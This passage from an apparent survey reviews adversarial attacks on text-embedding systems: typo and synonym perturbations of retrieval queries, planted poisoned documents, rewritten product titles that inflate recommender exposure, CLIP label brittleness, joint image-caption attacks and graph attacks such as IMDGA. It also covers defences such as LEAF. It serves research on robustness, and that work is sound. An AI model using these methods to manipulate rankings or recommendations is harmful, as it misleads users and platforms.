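On MS MARCO, typing errors hurt some models much more than others. Contriever lost about 42% of its score and BGE-M3 about 17%, while the three general-purpose language models lost only 6% to 12%. Size alone can't explain the difference, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost about 27%. Synonyms lowered every model's score by 22% to 27%, and paraphrases by 13% to 20%. For the general-purpose models, a single synonym lowered the score roughly two to four times as much as a single typing error. A 25% loss would lower GTE's score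 from 46.0 to 34.5.

Short queries account for part of the damage. MS MARCO queries average six words, so replacing one word changes a sixth of the text. Queries in HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, average almost 18 words, and paraphrasing them reduced the models' performance by only about 3%. This fits the limit on displacement in the previous section, which grows with the share of words replaced. Li and colleagues also attribute the difference to query length, though the two collections differ in other ways too.

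On NQ, a set of questions that people typed into Google, swapping words hurt several newer language models more than the older Contriever, which lost only about 3%. In most of these language models, each token draws only on earlier tokens, so a swap changes the context of every word that follows. That would explain the result, but when Li and colleagues converted a small Qwen3 model to use context on both sides and retrained it, its robustness did not consistently improve. They suspect that the retraining was too brief. Removing small words mainly hurt BGE-M3, which lost about 20% on NQ and 16% on HotpotQA.

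A seller can't usually edit a shopper's query, so these losses don't translate directly into what a seller could gain. If the query vector q moves by δ, the scores of all pages change together, and the gap between pages d₁ and d₂ changes by

δ · (d₁ − d₂)

A change that raises both pages' scores equally does not affect their order, but an edit to the seller's own page changes only that page's score.

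Li and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3's embedding model, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger models generally lost less performance, especially when individual words were changed through misspellings, synonyms or the removal of small words. On NQ, for example, misspellings reduced the smallest model's performance by 17.4% and the largest model's by 10.1%. Size helped less with reordered and paraphrased queries, and the benefit depended on the dataset. The comparison covered only three models from one developer, so these patterns may not hold for other models.

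### Planted documents

An attacker can also add a document to the search index. Search researchers call this corpus poisoning, but it counts as evasion here because it leaves the training data unchanged. Li and colleagues added 10 or 50 documents to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million. The attacker had full access to the retriever and used its gradients to choose each document's 50 tokens, so that the document's vector was close to those of a cluster of training queries. Li and colleagues then ran new queries and counted how often a planted document appeared in the top 20 results.

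The table gives this success rate for 50 planted documents.

| Retriever | Parameters | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
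| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

Contriever was especially vulnerable. Planting only ten documents among HotpotQA's 5.2 million was enough to reach the top 20 results for 94.4% of the new queries. This is probably because Contriever ranks by dot product without rescaling its vectors to length 1, so a planted document with a very long vector can score highly for many queries even if its direction isn't close to any of theirs. The other seven models use cosine similarity, which removes this advantage.

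GTE resisted every attempt, but nobody outside its maker can say why because its training details are not public. The result also covers only one attack method, and a different search might have found a successful attack. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were again harder to attack on HotpotQA, where the success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. On NQ, however, the middle model resisted attacks slightly better than the largest.

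The planted documents were meaningless fragments of words in several languages, which no shopper would mistake for a product page. They show how far an unconstrained attacker can go, but they are a poor guide to what a seller could achieve with readable prose.

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that raises a document's search ranking for a chosen query. The attack represents the document's sentences as vectors and shifts them towards the query, within limits meant to keep them close to the original meaning. It then turns the shifted vectors back into words and inserts the new text into the document. It needs neither the ranking model's internals nor a trained imitation of the model. On MS MARCO, it moved almost 96% of the documents ranked between 51st and 100th into the top ten, along with 65% of those ranked between 996th and 1,000th.

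These effects are much larger than Li and colleagues found for most of their retrievers, but the tasks differ. Bigdeli and colleagues attacked neural ranking models, which they distinguish from the retrieval models that make the first selection. Their attacker also knew the query in advance, whereas Li and colleagues' planted documents had to work for new queries. It is also hard to decide what counts as an error. If the seller adds a true sentence about keeping coffee hot, and the page rises for "flask for coffee", the higher ranking is arguably correct. The attack is clearly harmful when the added text makes a page look relevant to a need that the product doesn't meet.

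### Rewritten product titles

Recommenders used to rely mainly on records of who bought what, so an attacker who wanted to promote a product had to create fake users. Many newer ones also use the product's text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the title alone could promote a product, using data from Amazon's sports, beauty and toys categories. They mainly targeted Recformer, which represents users and products through the text of product titles.

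The attacker had black-box access. For each trial title, the experimenters used a random tenth of the users to measure exposure. Exposure is the share of users who would find the product among their 50 recommendations. They tried the attacks on Recformer as published, with its encoder fixed, and again after fine-tuning it on each category. The table gives the average change in exposure, with the fixed model's figure first in each cell and the fine-tuned model's second.

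| Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding positive words | −14% / −16% | −15% / −10% | 0% / −5% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5 to attract customers | +4% / +1% | +27% / −18% | +25% / −9% |
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | +427% / +220% | +365% / +212% | +264% / +196% |
| Inserted punctuation (PuncAttack) | +303% / +257% | +261% / +194% | +183% / +183% |
| Contextual word swaps (BERT-Attack) | +386% / +326% | +490% / +351% | +216% / +222% |
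| Synonyms (TextFooler) | +448% / +312% | +520% / +337% | +409% / +303% |

Adding promotional words such as "great" and "amazing" never raised average exposure in Recformer, although the paper remarks generally that even simple insertions can do so. Attacks that searched for effective edits increased exposure several-fold. The geometry predicts this gap between arbitrary and chosen displacements.

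Exposure remained low in absolute terms. Each user gets 50 recommendations from 11,924 toys, so the average toy reaches about 0.42% of users. TextFooler raised the average exposure of its targets in the fixed model from 0.44% to 2.23%, or from about 85 to 433 of the 19,412 users. This would be a large gain for a seller, but the platform might not notice it, because the recommender's overall nDCG@10 only fell from 0.0238 to 0.0237, even though a tenth of all products were targets.

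Fake users did much worse. In the toys category, 1,000 of them raised a product's exposure only from 0.42% to 0.48%. The synonyms also raised the exposure of news articles in a fine-tuned Recformer from 0.7% to 4.6%. Popular products gained more than unpopular ones.

The attacker queried the actual model in both the fixed and fine-tuned cases, so the comparison between them doesn't reflect the advantage of having a public copy of the encoder. Fine-tuning reduced the gain in ten of the twelve comparisons that involved a searching attack, and made almost no difference in the other two. It also improved the recommendations considerably, so the added robustness may come from a better fit to the data. The fine-tuned models were still easy to manipulate.

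Zhang and colleagues used only automatic scores to check whether the edited titles kept their meaning. The cosine similarity between the original titles and TextFooler's versions averaged 0.71 to 0.82 on the fixed model, but such a figure can hide poor substitutions. "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park" became "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park", and its exposure rose from 1.1% to 7.0%. A children's "Smart Tablet" became a "Canny Table", which names the wrong product, and its exposure rose from 0.8% to 7.7%. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from edits that a seller could not use honestly, or perhaps profitably.

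The attack would also be difficult to carry out on a live platform. With TextFooler, it needed about 84 to 104 queries per title against the fixed model, and each query returned the product's exposure across thousands of users, which sellers don't normally see. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to query a large recommender repeatedly. A seller with a copy of a fixed encoder could run the search offline, but would still need realistic purchase histories to test against.

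### Edits that carry over to another model

An attacker who can't query the real system might prepare the edit on a different one. Results for this approach differ sharply between studies. In Li and colleagues' tests, documents made to attack one retriever succeeded against another less than 1% of the time for every pair of models, even when the target was the fragile Contriever. Zhang and colleagues found that titles written against TALLRec and CoLLM, two recommenders built on Meta's LLaMA model, raised exposure in both but lowered it in Recformer, which uses a different language model.

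Wang and colleagues report much higher attack success rates. They took texts that SemAttack had written against BERT and tested them on DeBERTa models without querying those models first. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The largest DeBERTa answered wrongly on 90.5% of the misspelled texts, and the smaller version was wrong no more often. But misspellings had caused errors in BERT on only 21.2% of the texts, so the 90.5% presumably counts only texts that had already worked against BERT. If so, an attacker starting with an arbitrary text would succeed far less often.

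The studies also set different standards for success. With three possible answers, it is fairly easy to produce a wrong one. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong answer, the same misspelled texts succeeded 65.5% of the time, and the success rate of BERT-Attack's texts fell from 83.4% to 37.2%. The standard for a planted document is much stricter, since it has to outrank millions of others. The displacement must then be in the right direction for the new model, and separately trained encoders do not necessarily share directions. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first train a close imitation of the target, and such attackers might do considerably better.

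### One word in a post about shares

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested three models that used Twitter posts and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 companies from 2014 to 2016 and the models were older neural networks, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

The attacker couldn't alter other people's posts, so the attack added one post that quoted an existing one with a single word replaced. The experimenters used the models' gradients to choose which post to quote and which word to replace, and they took the replacements from lists of words with similar vectors.

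The attack reversed 16% to 20% of correct predictions when it used the better of two search methods for each model. A randomly chosen edit reversed 4.5% for Stocknet, 5.1% for FinGRU and 11.9% for FinLSTM. The advantage of searching was large for the first two models and smaller for FinLSTM, which was sensitive to almost any added post. Replacing the original post was considerably more effective than adding an altered copy beside it, presumably because the original no longer counteracted the altered version.

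Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who bought whatever Stocknet expected to rise and sold it a day later. After about two years, a $10,000 portfolio fell to about $7,500 even without the attack, and to about $4,300 with it. The simulation assumes that the attacker's posts always enter the model's input.

The replacements also did not reliably keep the meaning, and the study reports no human check. "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks", and "at moment" became "at playday". Both changes had passed a test of word-vector similarity.

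## When text embeddings decide how images are labelled and found

The classifiers in the previous section made predictions about texts. Image systems also use text to define the categories they sort pictures into. If a marketplace sorts sellers' photographs by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a water bottle", changing one phrase can affect the result for every photograph on the site.

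### How CLIP turns labels into a classifier

OpenAI introduced CLIP, the image-and-text model from the first section, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is trained on batches of captioned pictures. For each batch, the software computes the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs relative to all the others. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives a million similarities, of which 1,000 belong to true pairs.

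CLIP can then label photographs without further training. Let x be the embedding of a photograph and t_k the embedding of the description of class k, both of length 1. CLIP gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(100 x · t_k) / Σ_j exp(100 x · t_j)

The factor of 100 is CLIP's scale, which the model learns during training, up to a cap of 100. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of x · (t₁ − t₂), so this is a linear classifier with the weight vector w = t₁ − t₂. OpenAI's *CLIP* also describes the text encoder as outputting a linear classifier when given the class names. Rewording a label changes w while the photograph stays the same, unlike in the earlier margin argument, where w was fixed and an edit changed the input.

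Suppose a photograph of the seller's bottle has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a water bottle" and 0.25 with "a photo of a vase". Multiplied by 100, these become 27 and 25, and the probabilities are

1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88% for the bottle and 12% for the vase

If the operator rewords the first label and its cosine with the photograph falls by 0.02, the two classes become equally likely. This can happen when the label's vector turns only about 1.2 degrees directly away from the photograph's, so the cosine between the old and new label vectors is 0.9998.

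Most rewordings move the vector much farther than that, but not directly away from any particular photograph. A displacement of length 0.3 in a random direction in 768 dimensions would typically change a photograph's cosine by 0.3 / √768 ≈ 0.011, which would flip about 3% of the photographs with a margin of 0.02. Real photographs are less independent than this calculation assumes, because similar ones have similar embeddings and tend to flip together.

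Rewording a label can raise or lower its score for nearly all photographs. Tran and Rossetto (2025) note in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy largely separate regions of the shared space. A rewording that moves a label towards the image region therefore brings it closer to most pictures, whatever they depict. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) studies an extreme case, a "hub" text whose embedding lies close to many unrelated images.

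Operators can also benefit from this sensitivity. CLIP's makers improved its accuracy by rewording the labels, for example by putting the class name in the phrase "a photo of a ...". The seller can't normally edit the marketplace's labels, so attacks that change the labels matter mainly where a site lets users define categories or tags. Image search is more exposed to wording changes, because it ranks pictures against text that each user writes.

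### Image search with reworded queries

Tran and Rossetto tested how much the results of an image search change when users word the query differently. They took 190 queries from the 2016 to 2022 rounds of TRECVID, an annual evaluation of video search, and ranked about one million still frames from web videos for each query. They edited the queries in three ways:

- Changing the surface through typing errors, upper or lower case, and punctuation.
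- Changing the syntax by keeping only the keywords or only the nouns and adjectives, sometimes in shuffled order.
- Changing the wording through synonyms and paraphrases.

The study compared seven models. Four are standard CLIP models of different sizes, trained on English captions from LAION, a public collection of web images. A fifth, LAION5B, has a multilingual text encoder. EVA02-L14 uses Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 as its text encoder. FARE2-H14 is a version of the largest standard model, trained further to resist character noise.

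To compare the original ranking A with the new ranking B, Tran and Rossetto used rank-biased overlap:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_k p^(k−1) · |A_k ∩ B_k| / k

Here A_k and B_k are the top k results in each list, so each term contains the share of those results that the lists have in common. Instability is 1 − RBO, with p = 0.99. This is the standard formula. The paper prints it with an extra division that would give even identical rankings an instability of about 0.95, which is probably a misprint. With p = 0.99, the first ten depths carry about 10% of the weight and the first hundred about 63%, so the measure covers far more than the first page of results.

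The baseline instability was 0.568, so the original and edited queries shared about 43% of their results on this weighted average. Typing errors and punctuation changed the rankings least, though adding a single full stop still had some effect. Reducing a query to its keywords or nouns changed the rankings much more. Shuffling the words that remained made less difference than removing the other words, which suggests that CLIP largely ignores word order. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the original and new results.

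Word position probably still matters in longer texts. *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, a summary of research at the Canadian institute Mila, reports that CLIP-style models concentrate on the early words of a caption because most of their training captions are short. So an edit near the start of a long product description may have more effect than the same edit near the end.

EVA02-L14, FARE2-H14 and LAION5B were significantly more stable than the other models. EVA02-L14 performed best on paraphrases but consistently poorly on queries cut down to keywords, so users who type full sentences might prefer a different model from those who type keywords.

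Tran and Rossetto also asked whether the rankings changed more than the movement of the query's embedding would justify. Their brittleness index is

B = log(instability × distance between queries / distance moved)

The distance between queries is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between original queries, and the distance moved is the cosine distance between a query and its edited version. Suppose the original queries are 0.6 apart on average. If a full stop moves a query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, then B = log 12 ≈ 2.5. If a paraphrase moves it by 0.15 and causes an instability of 0.6, then B = log 2.4 ≈ 0.9. The paraphrase causes three times as much instability, but B is higher for the full stop because its instability is larger relative to the distance it moves the query.

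The study found the same pattern in its real data, where the largest overreactions came from formally small edits, such as changes to punctuation and case. EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 were the least brittle, while LAION5B was very brittle despite its low instability.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the index. Cosine distance is half the square of the displacement's length. If one edit moves a query half as far as another in the same direction, it changes every image's score by half as much and might reorder about half as many results, but its cosine distance is only a quarter as large. The smaller edit therefore counts as more brittle on the index, although the encoder responded to both in the same way. Dividing by the displacement's length would be fairer. The finding that a full stop changes the results at all doesn't depend on the index, and that behaviour is hard to defend in a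 search engine.

Instability does not measure how much worse the results became, because many of a million video frames fit a query equally well, and a new wording may bring up different ones.

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, report smaller changes for captions such as "A photo of a young female academic". Replacing "an image of" with "a picture of" preserved 89% of the top 100 images, and dropping the phrase preserved 79%. A language model's paraphrase of the whole caption preserved 64%, and replacing both "young" and "female" with synonyms preserved 63%, so the words that describe the picture matter more than the introductory phrase. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that some of those synonyms may have changed the meaning slightly.

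The same study reports correlations below 0.04 between the complete rankings, which would mean that rewording a caption reorders the images almost at random. But swapping "image" for "picture" kept about 93% of the top 1,000, which would be very unlikely if the rankings were nearly unrelated. A software error in computing the correlation seems more likely, and the overlap figures are the safer evidence.

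### Training the text encoder to withstand typing errors

FARE2-H14, one of the steadier models above, comes from Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They call their method LEAF. It trains a copy φ_θ of CLIP's text encoder to give a misspelled text the vector that the original encoder φ₀ gives the correct text. For each training text t, the method looks for the most damaging version t′ that differs by one character, then adjusts the copy to reduce

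‖φ₀(t) − φ_θ(t′)‖²

Because the target is the original vector, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the image encoder or anything else that uses the embeddings.

Finding the worst t′ exactly would take too long, so LEAF approximates it. It tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the vector most, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. With a small CLIP model, attacking 128 texts this way took about 3 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer, an earlier attack. The full training used 80,000 captions.

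LEAF also rejects edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, an edit could turn "bear" into "beer", and training would pull the vectors of two different things together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the rule on a CLIP model whose image encoder was already robust to altered pixels. Before LEAF training, the model correctly labelled 74.7% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell to 65.5% after LEAF training without the rule, and to 72.6% with it. The vectors of different class labels had moved closer together, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

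The table compares three standard CLIP models with versions in which both encoders are robust. In the news test, each model sorts articles into four topics, each represented by an image, which reverses the usual roles of image and text in CLIP. In the retrieval test, a caption from MSCOCO should bring up its own photograph first, and the attacker tries to push the caption's vector towards that of an unrelated sentence, such as one about a pyramid.

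| Model | News, clean | News, 1 character changed | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval, 2 characters changed | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, standard | 74.4% | 44.7% | 49.1% | 30.7% | 76.4% |
| ViT-L/14, robust | 78.0% | 63.2% | 48.7% | 40.2% | 72.6% |
| ViT-H/14, standard | 71.1% | 37.6% | 58.6% | 39.3% | 77.2% |
| ViT-H/14, robust | 72.3% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 49.3% | 76.8% |
| ViT-g/14, standard | 67.3% | 35.8% | 60.6% | 37.5% | 77.8% |
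| ViT-g/14, robust | 66.7% | 46.3% | 56.0% | 48.7% | 72.0% |

Assuming that articles misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack success rate on news fell from 40% with the standard ViT-L/14 to 19% with the robust one, and from 47% to 31% for ViT-g/14. Changing a single character still caused many errors. The robust ViT-L/14 did much worse on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, where one changed character lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 23.2%, compared with a drop from 71.2% to 6.8% for the standard model. The attacker was allowed to create new English words in these classification tests, so some edits may have changed the meaning.

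The ImageNet column includes the accuracy lost by making the image encoder robust. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced only the text encoder, accuracy fell by 3.0 points for ViT-L/14, 0.2 for ViT-H/14 and 1.5 for ViT-g/14.

LEAF's text encoder was also tested in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text embeddings. In the older version 1.5, changing one well-chosen character in an MSCOCO caption lowered the average cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings to 0.56 with the standard encoder and 0.87 with LEAF's. LEAF's encoder helped the pictures much less. A score for how well the picture fits the original caption fell from 31.5 to 27.5 with the standard encoder, and from 31.0 to 28.0 with LEAF's. On captions from Flickr30K, another collection of photographs, the standard encoder scored slightly higher after one changed character, at 30.7 against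 30.4.

LEAF's advantage was clearer when two characters were changed. On MSCOCO, the scores were 25.2 with LEAF and 23.0 without it, and for the newer SDXL generator they were 27.1 and 24.7. Reducing the displacement of the embedding helps, but the picture improves much less than the embedding does.

All these attacks changed characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out word replacements because they often alter the meaning, citing an earlier study in which 56.5% of such attacks did so. Tran and Rossetto's experiment did test LEAF on changes in wording. The LEAF encoder was steadier overall than the standard models, but synonyms and paraphrases still changed its rankings. Training on paraphrases addresses this problem more directly. In an example from *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024), the standard CLIP model returned different images for two queries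 that differed only in the word "was", while a model trained on paraphrases returned the same images for both.

### Editing the photograph and the caption together

Our seller can alter both the product's photograph and its caption. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) tested what altering both adds to altering only one. Their method, Co-Attack, starts with the text because words allow only discrete changes. It uses BERT-Attack to replace one token in the caption, choosing the replacement that moves the text embedding most. It then changes each of the image's pixel values by at most 2/255 of the full range, too little for most people to notice.

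Let x and x′ be the embeddings of the original and altered images, and t′ the embedding of the altered caption. The pixel changes aim to increase

L(x′, x) + 3 L(x′, t′)

where L measures how different two embeddings are. The second term pushes the image away from the altered caption. If the attacker edits image and text separately, the two embeddings may move in the same direction and still match.

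The table gives the attack success rates for a CLIP model on Flickr30K. An attack counts as successful if the correct match no longer comes first.

| Edit | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| Image only | 56.2% | 43.7% |
| Both, chosen separately | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| Both, coordinated (Co-Attack) | 73.8% | 58.1% |

In the search for captions, adding a separately chosen text edit to the image edit raised the success rate by about 8 points. If the two attacks worked independently, the combined success rate would be 1 − 0.804 × 0.438, or about 65%, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Coordinating them added another 10 points. The image edit still had most of the effect, which isn't surprising, since the attacker could adjust thousands of pixels but only one token.

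Caption edits become more effective than image edits when the attacker has to prepare them on a different model from the target. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) reports results for Co-Attack edits made against ALBEF, which has an additional encoder that combines image and text. On ALBEF itself, the caption edit succeeded 9.2% of the time, the image edit 75.5% and both together 77.2%. When the same edits were used against CLIP in caption retrieval, the rates were 21.0%, 7.2% and 23.6%. Adding the caption edit to the image edit therefore raised the success rate by less than 2 percentage points on ALBEF and by more than 16 on CLIP.

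Pixel changes probably exploit details of one particular image encoder, whereas replacing an informative word affects any model that reads the caption. For the same reason, the result is limited evidence about robustness. BERT-Attack can replace a word with its opposite, as the previous section described, so some altered captions may no longer fit their photographs, and a model should rank those captions lower.

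Newer attacks mostly try to make joint edits to image and text carry over to other models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) argues that earlier methods rely too heavily on the altered version of one input when they edit the other. Its method shuffles parts of the image and uses several sampled images to choose the text edit, which significantly improved transfer in its tests. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) also attributes poor transfer to a lack of variety. Its method edits the text once, then edits the image without returning to the text.

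The text edit is still easier to notice than the image edit. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that inserts the same word into many captions, and acknowledges that readers can still see it. It is unclear how well LEAF would withstand a joint attack on image and text, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and tested them only against edits to one input at a time.

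## How changed text spreads through a graph

A graph network combines the text embeddings of linked items before it makes a prediction. If the marketplace links the seller's bottle to a lunch box, a rucksack and a bicycle cage that shoppers bought with it, the network uses all four embeddings to make its prediction about the bottle. The bottle's text therefore affects its own prediction less than it would in a plain classifier, but it also affects the predictions for other sellers' products.

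### Two rounds of averaging

The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard example of message passing. Each layer gives node v the new vector

h_v = σ( Σ_u W x_u / √(d_v d_u) )

The sum runs over v and its neighbours, x_u is the current vector of node u, and W is a learned matrix. The function σ is a non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. d_u is the number of vectors in u's own sum, so a node with three neighbours has d = 4. GCNs normally include v itself in the sum, as does the example below, although Ma and colleagues write the sum over the neighbours alone.

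Suppose every product has three neighbours, so each of the four vectors in a sum gets the weight 1/4. We leave out W and σ to see the effect of averaging alone. The seller rewords the bottle's page, which moves its embedding by 0.30.

After the first layer, the bottle and each of its three neighbours have moved by 0.30 / 4 = 0.075. In the second layer, the bottle averages four vectors that have all moved by 0.075, so it stays at 0.075. If no two of the bottle's neighbours are linked to each other, each neighbour averages two vectors that moved by 0.075 and two that didn't move, so its shift falls to 0.0375. Products two links away, which the first layer didn't reach, now move by about 0.019.

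A product without neighbours averages only its own vector, so it keeps the full displacement of 0.30. Neighbours dilute the displacement by spreading it across products. If the six products two links away are all different, the displacements of the ten affected products still add up to 0.30.

Whether dilution protects the bottle depends on its neighbours' scores, because a linear classifier's score for an average is the average of the individual scores. If all the products involved score 0.10 and the edit points straight at the boundary, a displacement of 0.30 would flip the bottle's prediction in a plain classifier. Averaging reduces the displacement to 0.075, which leaves the bottle with a score of 0.025. If the neighbours are mixed and the averaged score is only 0.05, a displacement of 0.075 is enough to flip the prediction. A neighbour with an averaged score of 0.03 also flips, at a displacement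 of 0.0375, even though its own text is unchanged.

In real graphs, the number of links varies more from product to product. If one of the bottle's neighbours is a bestseller with 99 neighbours of its own, the weight between them is 1 / √(4 × 100) = 0.05 instead of 0.25, so the edit has little effect on the bestseller. Products with few links are more affected by changes to their own text and to their neighbours' text. The example also ignores that the learned matrices can stretch or shrink a displacement depending on its direction.

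### Measuring influence

Researchers describe this spread with the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each number in one node's output changes when each number in another node's input changes. Fan and colleagues define the influence of node v on node u after k layers as

I(u, v, k) = ‖ E[ ∂x_u^(k) / ∂x_v^(0) ] ‖₁

Here x_v^(0) is the embedding of v's text, x_u^(k) is u's vector after k layers, and E denotes an average. Dividing by the summed influence of all nodes on u gives v's share. In the example, the bottle's text has a share of 1/4 in its own output, 1/8 in each neighbour's and 1/16 in the output of a product two links away. These are the same fractions as before. Learned matrices would not change them as long as σ is left out, because the matrices cancel in the division.

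Influence measures sensitivity without regard to direction, so it helps an attacker decide where to look, but not which words to use.

### An attack that looks beyond the edited node

IMDGA, the attack by Fan and colleagues, also searches for the words. It has three stages, and the last runs only if the first two fail.

The first stage finds the words that matter most to the node and its neighbours, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The method masks different combinations of words and records a score f, which adds up the network's predictions for the node and its neighbours. For a text of m words, the value of word i is

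φ(i) = Σ_S |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [ f(S) − f(S ∪ {i}) ]

where S is the set of words already masked. The formula averages the damage done by masking word i over all the orders in which one could mask the words. Take the two-word text "steel bottle", and let the score be 0.9 with both words visible, 0.4 without "bottle", 0.8 without "steel" and 0.2 without either. The value of "bottle" is then the average of 0.9 − 0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.55, and the value of "steel" is 0.15. Together they account for the whole fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Longer texts have far too many combinations, so IMDGA tests only a sample.

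In the second stage, a language model proposes plausible replacements for the important words. IMDGA rates each replacement by the gap between the two most probable labels, added up over the node and its neighbours. A small gap means the network is close to changing its prediction.

If the label still hasn't changed, the third stage removes links. It looks for nodes that have small gaps and few links and are strongly influenced by the target, then removes the links that contribute most to the correct predictions. Removing links also weakens the dilution. In the worked example, the bottle keeps a displacement of 0.075 with three neighbours, 0.083 with two, 0.113 with one and the full 0.30 with none.

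Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four citation networks, where the task is to predict each paper's field. The table gives attack success rates against a two-layer GCN with Sentence-BERT embeddings. SemAttack, HLBB and TextHoaxer are text attacks that the researchers adapted to graphs. The average number of neighbours is calculated from the numbers of nodes and links.

| Graph | Average neighbours | SemAttack | HLBB | TextHoaxer | IMDGA |
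|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.7 | 7.2% | 43.1% | 27.4% | 92.8% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 4.4% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 95.2% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 16.0% | 27.7% | 28.7% | 85.9% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 13.7 | not finished in 12 hours | 35.1% | 36.4% | 47.8% |

SemAttack reached only 4.4% on Cora, compared with 97.6% on Yelp reviews. Dilution probably explains part of the drop, but the experimenters also held all the attacks to the same limit on how far the text's embedding could move, and SemAttack was designed for a different kind of classifier. IMDGA did much worse on ogbn-arxiv, where papers have the most neighbours, as dilution would lead us to expect. But HLBB and TextHoaxer did better there than on Cora, so the number of neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Ogbn-arxiv has 40 fields and Cora has seven, so a paper in ogbn-arxiv may lie closer to a boundary between fields.

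The comparison in the table also favours IMDGA because the other three attacks can't remove links. Fan and colleagues ran a separate test on 100 Cora papers to measure what each stage contributes. The full attack succeeded on 91.8% of them. The text-only rates mentioned earlier, 66.1% with important words and 29.5% with random ones, come from the same test. Links therefore account for about 26 points and the choice of words for about 37. The text-only rate of 66% is a fairer comparison with SemAttack's 4%.

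Another variant rated replacements only by how much they lowered the predicted probability for a single node, and it had a 37.0% success rate. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks should consider the neighbours. But success here means changing the target's own label, and it isn't obvious why considering the neighbours would help with that. The simpler rating also seems to have dropped the gap between the top two labels and a bonus for replacements that flip a prediction, and either omission could explain the result.

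IMDGA also seems to have damaged predictions it didn't target. On Cora, it targeted about 270 papers and flipped the predictions for about 257. Accuracy on the test set fell from 82.1% to 61.5%, a loss of about 447 correct predictions among 2,166 papers. If the experimenters measured accuracy on the whole test set with all the edits in place, at least 190 papers outside the target group must have lost their correct label. Some of this damage comes from the removed links. The gap was smaller for HLBB, which changes only text, with 112 correct predictions lost and 63 targets flipped, but the results varied too much between runs to rely on that difference.

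Changing the graph network made little difference to the attack's success rate. On Cora with Sentence-BERT, the rate ranged from 84% to 95% across seven systems, including GNNGuard, which was built to resist attacks, and two systems that fine-tune the encoder on the graph.

### What the attacker has to see

Fan and colleagues call their setting black-box, but the attacker has access to a lot of information. Each query must return the label probabilities that the network would compute for the edited node and all its neighbours with the trial text in place. The attacker also needs the correct labels of these nodes to rank the words. The influence measure requires derivatives, which predictions alone don't provide, although someone who knows all the links could estimate them as in the worked example.

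The attack can also require many queries. It may change up to 30% of a text and considers 30 candidates for each word, so a 100-word text could require 900 trial versions, in addition to the masked versions in the first stage.

Our seller has far less access than this. The marketplace may show the category it assigned to the bottle, but not the probabilities behind that choice or those for a rival's lunch box. The seller also can't remove links that come from shoppers' purchases. An author in a citation network has a little more control, because they can drop a reference from their own new paper, though not a citation from someone else's.

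Differences in access to the model's output probably explain some of the differences in the table. HLBB and TextHoaxer use only the predicted label, not the probabilities, which is closer to what a seller would see. On Cora, they succeeded on 23% and 17% of the targets, respectively. These rates are probably better estimates of the risk from an outsider who changes only text, although they still assume that the attacker can submit trial texts repeatedly.

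### Adding new nodes

Sellers can also create new listings, and new nodes escape a limit that rewording has to respect. If a product has d neighbours with the mean embedding x̄, then a new neighbour with the embedding x′ moves that mean by

(x′ − x̄) / (d + 1)

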